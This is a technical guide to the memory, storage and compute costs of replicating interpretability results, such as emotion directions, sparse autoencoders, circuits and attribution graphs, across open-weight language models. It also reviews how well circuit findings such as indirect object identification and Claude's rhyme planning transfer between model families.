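### Memory, step by step

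A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, which is 4 at 32-bit precision, 2 at 16-bit and 1 at 8-bit. Gemma 2 27B takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 108 GB at 32 bits. On an 80 GB card, the 16-bit version leaves 26 GB for everything else, and the 32-bit version doesn't fit. Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 8 GB on a 24 GB card. A 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would fill that card.

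A model that generates text also needs an attention cache. For every earlier token it keeps the vectors that its attention heads will look up again, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B keeps 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers, so one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

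The key-value cache for an 8,000-token conversation needs about 1 GB of GPU memory, and twenty such conversations in parallel need 21 GB. This matters for steering experiments, in which the model writes many answers. A researcher who only reads activations from finished text can switch the cache off.

Stored activations can quickly fill the GPU's memory. One residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes, so saving one for each of the 32 layers takes 262 kB per token. For a batch of 32 prompts with 1,000 tokens each, that is 8.4 GB, more than the 24 GB card has left. Attention patterns take even more memory at these lengths, because each head has one number for every pair of tokens. Saving the patterns of all 1,024 heads takes 2 GB for a single 1,000-token prompt and 33 GB for a 4,000-token one.

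Saving only the activations the analysis needs, or averaging them along the way, reduces storage. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* covered 205,200 stories and all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, but Hollowell averaged over the tokens of each story and then over the stories for each emotion. The resulting 171 directions per layer take up about 145 MB.

Some methods also need a backward pass, which computes how much a small change in each activation would change the output. The software has to keep intermediate results from every layer until the pass is finished. If each layer keeps roughly 20 vectors of the residual stream's width for each token, these results take about 5 GB for 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights don't need gradients because these methods don't train the model, and forgetting to turn them off wastes another 16 GB.

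For every parameter, training with the usual optimiser stores the weight, its gradient and two running averages, which take 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. Retraining all of an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take 128 GB before any activations, more than either card has. An SAE is much smaller. One with 32,768 dictionary entries on Llama 3.1 8B has 268 million parameters in its encoder and decoder, and training them takes 4.3 GB.

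The table gives the smallest GPU that can run each job with the model at 16 bits. The backward pass is for one 1,000-token prompt, and the SAE has 32,768 entries and trains while the model is still loaded.

| Model size | Weights | Forward pass | Backward pass | SAE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB, barely | 24 GB, barely |
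| 12 billion | 24 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB, small batches | 80 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | neither | neither | neither |

Loading the weights at 8 bits lets the 12-billion-parameter model fit on the smaller card, but it can change the results. A safer way to save memory when training an SAE is to run the model first, write its activations to disk, and unload the model before training starts.

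### What each method costs

Finding a direction takes little compute because each prompt needs only one forward pass. Hollowell used about 30 hours of GPU time for the whole project, mostly to extract the emotion directions on one H100. That works out to at least roughly two stories per second in a 27-billion-parameter model. The geometric analyses afterwards needed no GPU. Finding a direction for false premises with a few hundred questions would take minutes.

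Steering takes longer because the model needs a separate pass for every token it generates, and controls add more runs. Running 200 questions with one real direction and three control directions, each at five strengths, produces 4,000 answers.

Patching one component at a time is more expensive still. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, so a full scan needs 1,056 patched runs for each pair of prompts. For 100 pairs that is 105,600 runs, and patching each of 20 token positions separately makes it 2.1 million. The usual shortcut, attribution patching, estimates every score from gradients:

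$$\hat{\Delta}(k) = \left(a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{corr}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of component $k$ on the clean or the corrupted prompt, and $F$ is the score that patching is meant to restore. If patching would raise one number in that output by 0.5, and $F$ rises by 4 for each unit of that number, the estimated increase in $F$ is 2. Estimating the effects of all 1,056 components takes one forward pass on the clean prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. The method approximates $F$ as linear in each component's output. This approximation can fail for large changes, so the highest-scoring components are worth checking with real patching.

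Methods that score the connections between components have even more to test, because 1,056 components make about 557,000 pairs. Gradients make this manageable, as the short CircuitKIT runs showed. Fitting a Jacobian lens also takes backward passes, so it needs a similar amount of memory.

The time needed to train an SAE depends mostly on the number of training tokens. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports about 13 minutes on one H100 for 50-million-token runs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which also used Gemma 2 2B and one H100, reports about 3 hours for 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion.

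Evaluation can take far longer than training. Chanin trained 16 SAEs in about 84 hours and saved 244 snapshots during training. Running six benchmarks on the snapshots took 500 to 650 hours, or three to four weeks on one GPU running nonstop.

| Job | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|
| One SAE, 50 million tokens (Brzozowski and Chung) | 13 minutes |
| One SAE, 300 million tokens (Chanin) | 3 hours |
| One SAE, 1.5 billion tokens (Chanin) | 12 hours |
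| Whole emotion-direction project, 27-billion-parameter model (Hollowell) | about 30 hours |
| Six benchmarks on 4 finished SAEs, five times each (Chanin) | 40 hours |
| Six benchmarks on 244 snapshots (Chanin) | 500–650 hours |

A replicator who only evaluates finished SAEs needs much less compute, since most of the benchmarks take between 5 and 40 minutes per SAE. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory and discarded runs, used two to three times the compute of the experiments in the paper, so anyone who plans only for the final runs will probably run out of compute.

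### Storing a billion activations

Saving a model's activations lets researchers train several SAEs on one layer, for instance with different dictionary sizes, after running the model only once. Each activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes, so a billion from one layer take 8.2 TB, and a billion from each of its 32 layers take 262 TB. Running the model again for every SAE and discarding the activations after use needs almost no disk space, but it repeats the most compute-intensive step.

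Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many of those activations need to be distinct. They trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with four dictionary sizes and three training lengths, up to 1.28 billion activations. For each combination, they tried eight buffers that held from 1/128 of the training length to all of it. They replayed the smaller buffers to reach the same training length, so only the number of distinct activations changed. They judged each SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that it reproduces.

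Quality rose quickly with buffer size and then levelled off. The next table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance in the longest runs. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 10.5 TB.

| Dictionary entries | Distinct activations | Passes over the buffer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
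| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

These are savings of 8 to 64 times, and they bring the smaller dictionaries within reach of an ordinary solid-state drive. To describe the pattern, Koriagin and colleagues borrow a formula from research on training language models with limited text. It converts a buffer of $U$ activations, each repeated $R$ times after its first use, into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

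$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition stops helping, and the simpler of the two fits puts it at 13.7. By that fit, 40 million activations replayed 32 times are worth about 530 million fresh ones. Ten million replayed 128 times are worth only 147 million, and further replays add almost nothing. In the better fit, $R^*$ shrinks as the dictionary grows, so repetition stops helping sooner for larger dictionaries.

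The same levelling-off appeared in two other layers of Llama, in three sizes of Qwen3 and with two other kinds of SAE. The exact saving is less certain. Halving the tolerance cut the largest dictionary's saving in the 640-million-activation runs from 8 times to 4. A dictionary of 32,000 entries needed a buffer twice as large on mathematical text as on Python code. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the small differences may be noise. Koriagin and colleagues did not time the runs. If producing an activation takes four times as much computation as training on it, replaying a buffer 32 times should in principle cut the total computation by a factor of 4.4, but reading from a slow disk could offset some of the gain.

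Replay is less useful for finding one rare feature. If we treat tokens as independent, a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a buffer of 20 million, and replay cannot add it. If it is present, it will typically appear only once or twice. Explained variance would barely change if the feature were missed. A replicator who wants to know whether Llama has a particular feature should therefore include plenty of text about the corresponding concept in the buffer.

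Short training has a similar effect, which grows with the size of the dictionary. In the same experiments, cutting training from 1.28 billion activations to 128 million lowered the best explained variance from 0.681 to 0.661 with 32,000 dictionary entries, and from 0.720 to 0.673 with 128,000. A very large dictionary is therefore a poor use of a small compute budget that allows only short runs.

### Borrowing dictionaries and servers

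Most replicators don't need to train an SAE, because laboratories have released theirs. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, in 2024, and later released a much larger set for Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the second set, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly 13,000 times the 8.2 TB in the example above, and training over a trillion parameters.

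*Gemma Scope 2*, a technical report by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), shows how the number of SAEs adds to the compute needed. The release includes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. The largest model has 62 layers and therefore 744 SAEs. One H100 would take about a year to train them at 12 hours each, the time Chanin needed for an SAE on a model about a tenth of the size.

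The release also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. In a 26-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for each of 351 combinations of layers, while separate transcoders need 26 decoders in total. In a 62-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder needs 1,953. Even Google released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

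With these dictionaries, someone with one GPU can study features in a 27-billion-parameter model. One of the largest, a million-entry SAE for Gemma 3 27B, has about 11 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 8B. It takes 23 GB at 16 bits and would only just fit on an 80 GB card beside the model. Someone who already knows which features matter can load only those entries.

In return, the replicator inherits choices that somebody else made. The most important ones in Gemma Scope 2 are these:

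- **Layers and sizes.** Only four layers per model, at roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85% of its depth, have dictionaries of 64,000 or a million entries. At any other layer the choice is 16,000 or 256,000.
- **Text.** The SAEs for the base models learned from text like Gemma 3's own pretraining data. The chat versions learned from Gemma's answers to prompts in two public datasets, so a concept that rarely comes up there may lack a feature.
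- **Seeds.** SAEs trained from several random seeds exist for only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at the four selected layers. For any other setting, nobody can tell from the release whether a feature would reappear in a second training run.
- **Starting point.** McDougall and colleagues did not train the chat SAEs from scratch but adapted them from the base ones. If a feature matches across the two, this is partly because both dictionaries started from the same place, so the match is weak evidence that post-training preserved the feature.

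Llama 3.1 8B has a separate set of released SAEs, Llama Scope, built differently and trained on different text, so using released SAEs to compare model families also means comparing the SAEs themselves.

Researchers can use shared servers to study models that don't fit on any single card. With the Python library NNsight, a researcher can write an intervention as ordinary code, such as replacing one head's output and saving the logits. The code can run on the researcher's own GPU or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets many people use the same copy. The server performs the intervention and returns only what the researcher asked to save. A European counterpart, eDIF, uses the same library and runs on a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers tried it in a pilot, with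 models including a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Slow downloads of activations were among the problems in that pilot because the files are so large. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, so all its layers produce 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens. Computing averages and scores on the server and downloading only those is much better. The service's operators also decide which models to host and in which number format. They may change either between two runs of the same script, so the replicator should record both.

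### What lower precision does to results

Two 16-bit formats are in common use. The older one, float16, keeps about three significant digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Some models produce residual stream values that exceed this limit and overflow. Bfloat16 covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits.

This happened to Hollowell with Gemma 2 27B. In float16, the residual stream at the layer under study contained invalid values, and a 32-bit run did not fit on the 80 GB card, so the study used bfloat16. To measure the effect of rounding, Hollowell used a card with more memory to recompute the directions for all 171 emotions in both bfloat16 and 32-bit, with 40 stories each. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.99998, where 1 means the same direction, and the lowest was 0.9998, a difference of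 about one degree. Running bfloat16 on two different types of GPU caused differences of about the same size.

Results at 8 bits look much less reassuring. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) revisited an earlier study that had run its two largest models at 8 bits for lack of memory. That study had found that emotion directions differ depending on whether the model reads a finished passage or writes its own text. Jeong repeated the writing procedure at 16 bits with eight other settings unchanged, which made it possible to compare the effects of method and precision.

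Jeong compared two sets of directions by computing the similarity between every pair of emotions in each set and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means both sets rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| What differs between the two sets | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing, both at 16 bits | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings of the writing procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
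| 16 bits or 8 bits, same writing procedure | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The effects don't simply add up. In Mistral, changing the method and the precision together gives more agreement than changing either alone. Treating the last row as a measure of precision would understate the damage from 8 bits in Mistral and overstate it in Llama. The eight settings, including the number of prompts, the token position and the layer, mattered even more than precision, so two studies can both extract emotions from generated text and still have almost nothing in common.

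Rounding alone probably doesn't explain the 0.22 and 0.53. The model generated its own text in both conditions, and Jeong recorded the activation halfway through each answer. A small rounding difference can change which token the model picks, after which the two answers diverge and the activations would come from different words. Hollowell's check gave both versions the same stories, which may account for part of the gap between the two studies. A cleaner test would be to save the text from one run and feed it to the model at both precisions.

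Jeong also describes the second row inconsistently, as involving an 8-bit run in the main text but as comparing two 16-bit runs in a figure caption. Only the caption fits the numbers, because an 8-bit run would have made the second and third rows identical. The precision test covers only two models and one 8-bit format, and Jeong calls it a pilot.

Float16 also produced invalid values in this study, from about layer 12 of 26 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Jeong used layer 9, which still worked, and found that the model's emotion geometry correlated only weakly with every other model's, at around 0.2. This may be a real property of a small base model or an effect of the number format. Jeong recommends rerunning the model in bfloat16 or at 32 bits.

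The choice of software seems to matter much less. When Jeong extracted the same directions from Llama 3.2 3B with two different libraries, the results had a cosine similarity of 0.999998. For a replication, bfloat16 is a sensible default, with a 32-bit check on a sample of the same text. Renting a larger card for an hour is usually enough for the 32-bit check. An 8-bit model is fine for trying out ideas, but a failure to replicate at 8 bits should not count against a finding until someone has reproduced the failure at 16 bits.

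### What a small budget leaves out

Whether studying fewer layers saves much compute depends on the method. A forward pass computes every layer, so Hollowell could extract directions at all 46 layers with little more compute than one layer would need. SAEs need a separate training run for each layer, so covering the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with the 3-hour runs would take 78 hours. This is why so many SAE studies look at a single layer near the middle. Their results provide little evidence about whether a feature sits at a comparable depth in another model.

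Researchers often cut the number of seeds next. Chanin trained the four 1.5-billion-token SAEs from one seed each because more would have cost too much. The shorter runs used three seeds for each of four variants, and all twelve took 36 hours in total, compared with 48 for the four long runs. With three seeds per variant, Chanin could also see how much scores vary between SAEs that differ only in their seed. To compare models, several short runs are usually a better use of the same money than one long run.

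Running a benchmark on less data can change the score. For one set of checks, Chanin saved compute by running a benchmark on one dataset instead of its usual two. The same SAE scored 0.208 on the reduced version and 0.287 on the full one. Replicators who reduce a benchmark this way can still fairly compare results within the reduced version, but not with published scores.

A small compute budget also means testing fewer models, and sometimes using a method that needs less compute for the additional ones. Koriagin and colleagues tested their replay result on Qwen3 with a less compute-intensive kind of SAE than they had used for most of the Llama runs. Replay worked in both models, so the change of SAE did little harm, but a failure in Qwen3 would have been hard to interpret because either the model or the SAE could have caused it.

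Short contexts are easier to overlook. Chanin trained the SAEs on 1,024-token passages, and McDougall and colleagues measured the reconstruction quality of theirs on passages of the same length. Tests at that length don't measure how well an SAE describes a model 20,000 tokens into a conversation. If the original finding concerns long conversations with an assistant, a replication on short passages tests a different claim.

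Discarding intermediate results sometimes saves little storage but makes later tests require another full run. In the second part of the emotion study, Hollowell ran Gemma over 25.1 million tokens of ordinary text to see where each emotion direction was most active, but kept the token-by-token values only for the 723 documents with the strongest activations. As a result, several of the original token-level findings remain untested, and testing them would mean running the model over the whole collection again. The analysis needed only one number per emotion and token, and at 16 bits these would have fit in 9 GB, compared with about 230 GB for the full activations from one layer.

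## Replicating circuits in other model families

A circuit takes more work to replicate than a direction, because the claim covers several components, what each one does and how they pass information to each other. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced, head by head, how the model does this, and most later work on circuits in other models starts from that account.

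### Finding and testing the circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Each sentence had a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The partner keeps the grammar but removes the information needed to choose a name.

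They then used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, so the answer may change because of another head that uses that output. Path patching swaps in the value from the partner sentence only on the head's direct route to one chosen destination. Wang and colleagues first chose the final logits as the destination. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, and they found that these heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. They next targeted the part of those three heads that determines where they attend, which led to four earlier heads, and repeated the process back towards the start of the model.

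| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | Uses that record to signal, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the same thing |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
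| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

The circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over partner sentences from the same template, and left the MLPs running. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%.

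A high faithfulness score does not show that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. A replicator who removes a head from Llama and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the head does nothing. Wang and colleagues also removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether performance would drop equally in both. It did for random sets, but a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so two teams could report different circuits for the same model just because they stopped searching at different points.

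### Same roles, different heads

The first replications used models similar to the original. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found all the same types of head in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each training checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every model size. Individual heads sometimes changed function later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits.

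One role did change between the families. Both have heads that lower the logit of a word they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads mostly lower the logit of "Mary" and hurt performance. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that they lower the logit of "John", the more repeated name, and improve performance.

A head's position in one model doesn't indicate its role in another. Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so one can compare their labels directly. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) is a negative name mover in GPT-2 small, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as an ordinary name mover in Pythia. Head 8.10 is an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small and a name mover in Pythia. One would expect these differences if head numbers are arbitrary, as Trott argues.

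The GPT-2 and Pythia circuits share most of the algorithm when their components are compared by role, but Sun and Toneva's congruity test found little similarity between their internal representations. Prompt wording also matters within a single model. In all three of their models, Rai and colleagues found pairs of IOI variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. A comparison between families should therefore use the same sentences in both.

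More recent work covers more families. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has one of the better designs, because it specifies the roles heads should play and then identifies the heads that fill them in each model. In its task, the model must infer which of several hidden contexts produced a sequence. The study looked for induction heads, heads that encode the context, and a causal link between the two, using the removal of random heads as a control. It found all three in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B.

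The location and organisation of circuits transfer less well. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages. Both models had dedicated circuitry for the same programming concepts, but the circuits involved different layers and built up differently. Two models are too few to tell whether architecture, data or random initialisation caused the differences. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes from three models of about 1 billion parameters that each new model needs its own search. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), the components that serve many tasks sat in early layers of GPT-2 small but in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia 160M. The evidence for that shift is weak, because random sets of heads of the same size did as well or better on the tasks where the Pythia set had any effect.

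*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a larger difference. Destroying 80% of IOI performance required removing two to five heads in three Pythia models but only one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. But the sharing also affects the count, because removing one set disturbs every head that uses it. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 28 heads share four sets, so that means seven heads at once.

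In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in layer 0, the first layer, for both IOI and factual recall. A head that two unrelated tasks need so early may do basic processing that every task needs. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, can't rule this out. Testing the model on ordinary text with the layer-0 head removed would show whether the head matters more generally. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of attention type.

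### Competition of Mechanisms on three models

The most thorough single replication concerns how a model responds when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the false answer from the prompt ("Google"). They concluded that a few attention heads determine which answer the model gives, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copied one.

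*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reran the study by Ortu and colleagues on its two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues had to repair the code and the data first. Ortu and colleagues had said that the models answered every prompt correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia on 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again for each model, leaving 6,098 to 13,120 per model. The final runs took 57 hours on one H100, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

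| Claim | GPT-2 small | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is readable at the subject ("iPhone") in early layers | Yes | No, mostly at the words after it | No, at the last word before the answer |
| The false answer is readable where it appears in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention contributes more than MLPs | Yes | Yes, over more layers | Little from either before about layer 23 |
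| A few heads decide the outcome | Yes | Yes, but more heads | Only weak evidence |

In GPT-2 small, attention contributed up to about 1.3 logits in favour of the false answer in a single layer, compared with 0.7 for the MLPs. Dotsinski and colleagues tested heads 10.7 and 11.10 causally by multiplying the attention from these heads to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Wang and colleagues had already identified these two heads as negative name movers in GPT-2, so the heads seem to suppress words from the prompt in both tasks.

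The intervention had a much smaller effect in Llama. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, or switching off the one that most favoured the copy, raised factual answers from 15% to only 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in Llama, or Dotsinski and colleagues may have picked the wrong ones. They chose heads with the logit lens, which they note may be unreliable in larger models, and they could not explain why about half of the final logits in Llama appeared in the last layer. Path patching would be a better way to look for the heads. Until someone tries it, the result does not show that Llama lacks specialised heads.

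Prompt wording had a large effect even within GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and, separately, turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The percentages below count only answers that were either the fact or the copy.

| Prompt | Factual answers | After strengthening the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
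| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question worked about as well as intervening on the heads, presumably because the model could no longer complete the sentence by repeating it. The 94% is less impressive than it looks because, after the intervention, GPT-2 gave a third answer to about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions, and factual answers rose only from 50% to 64% of the total. This is consistent with the heads suppressing copying but doing little to help recall.

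In the original experiments, the fact seemed to be stored at the subject, probably because of the prompts' topics. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The pattern disappeared in categories such as arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely reveals the answer. The intervention made factual answers the majority in only three categories, all about vehicles or technology. A second dataset gave similar results, but only 228 of its prompts remained after filtering. If Llama had been tested on a more balanced set of topics, a difference caused by the prompts might have been mistaken for a difference between the models.

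### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units, and each does many jobs. Attribution graphs use smaller ones. They rely on transcoders, the SAE-like networks that predict an MLP's output from its input $\mathbf{h}$. A transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

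where $f$ is an activation function, $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the predicted output of the MLP. An SAE describes what a layer contains at one point, whereas a transcoder describes a step of computation. Per-layer transcoders imitate one MLP each, while cross-layer ones also write to later layers.

To build a graph, the researcher runs one prompt and records which features are active. These features become nodes, along with the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The software then holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the effect of one feature on the next linear, so the software can compute it exactly. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of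 an "Austin" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 2. The software prunes weak nodes and edges. The researcher then groups similar features under labels and checks the result by switching features off or turning them up.

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. For IOI, this would leave out a large part of the explanation, because most of the known mechanism concerns attention.

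Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 and used it for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how the model reasons in multiple steps and how it avoids making up answers. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated before it answered "Austin". In another case, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before Claude began the second line, and changing that feature altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

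### Looking for Claude's planning in Qwen3

Outsiders can build such graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library from participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and transcoders now exist for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. *CodeCircuit* (2026) ran circuit-tracer on one GPU with the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B in bfloat16, kept at most 8,192 features per graph, and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

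Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the library to check five Qwen3 models for the kind of planning found in Claude. They split the planning claim into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably, and the 0.6- and 1.7-billion ones always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five improved even the models that had failed. These effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen blocked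 the route through other features, so the "accountant" features promote "an" at least partly through those other features.

The couplets gave a mixed result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. The largest model's normal rhyming accuracy is about 60%. But the words before the rhyme had not adapted to it. With the steering still on, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. In most of the graphs, Qwen retrieved the rhyme sound near the end of the second line.

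Half of the Claude finding recurs in Qwen3, but the other half mostly does not. That failure to replicate is weak evidence against the original finding, because these Qwen3 models rhyme poorly and signs of backward planning increased with model size. Hanna and Ameisen also used per-layer transcoders, whereas Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder for Claude, so both the tool and the model differed. They say the experiments need at least 40 GB of GPU memory and take about a day on a 140 GB card, and they recommend 3 TB of disk space.

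### Checking the method on a known mechanism

Running the method on a model whose mechanism is already known helps distinguish faults in the method from differences between models. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

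Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, trained on 100 million tokens. The graph for the 1711 prompt contained features that favour larger numbers, and finding them took much less manual work than in the original study, but the details matched less well. The top feature for the answer "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another has an effect only when the starting year is 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. A fourth promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it is active just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

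Both studies used the same model, so these differences must come from the methods. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many. Goodfire suspects that averaging over prompts would remove some of the clutter. A replicator who finds a tidy circuit in one family with patching and a messy one in another with transcoders could easily mistake this for a difference between the families.

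Goodfire also took part in a joint survey on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs without a GPU. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind contributed too, with Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath writing the introduction. The survey concludes that several independent implementations have reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly for less interesting behaviours because the models are small. Some of the contributors had developed the method, so this is not an outside verdict, but they are frank about its limits:

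- **Lost geometry.** Other evidence suggests that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Graphs of the same task show lookup features for particular combinations of numbers instead.
- **One prompt at a time.** A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general.
- **Error nodes.** In many graphs, so much of the computation passes through these that researchers can't trace the important steps.

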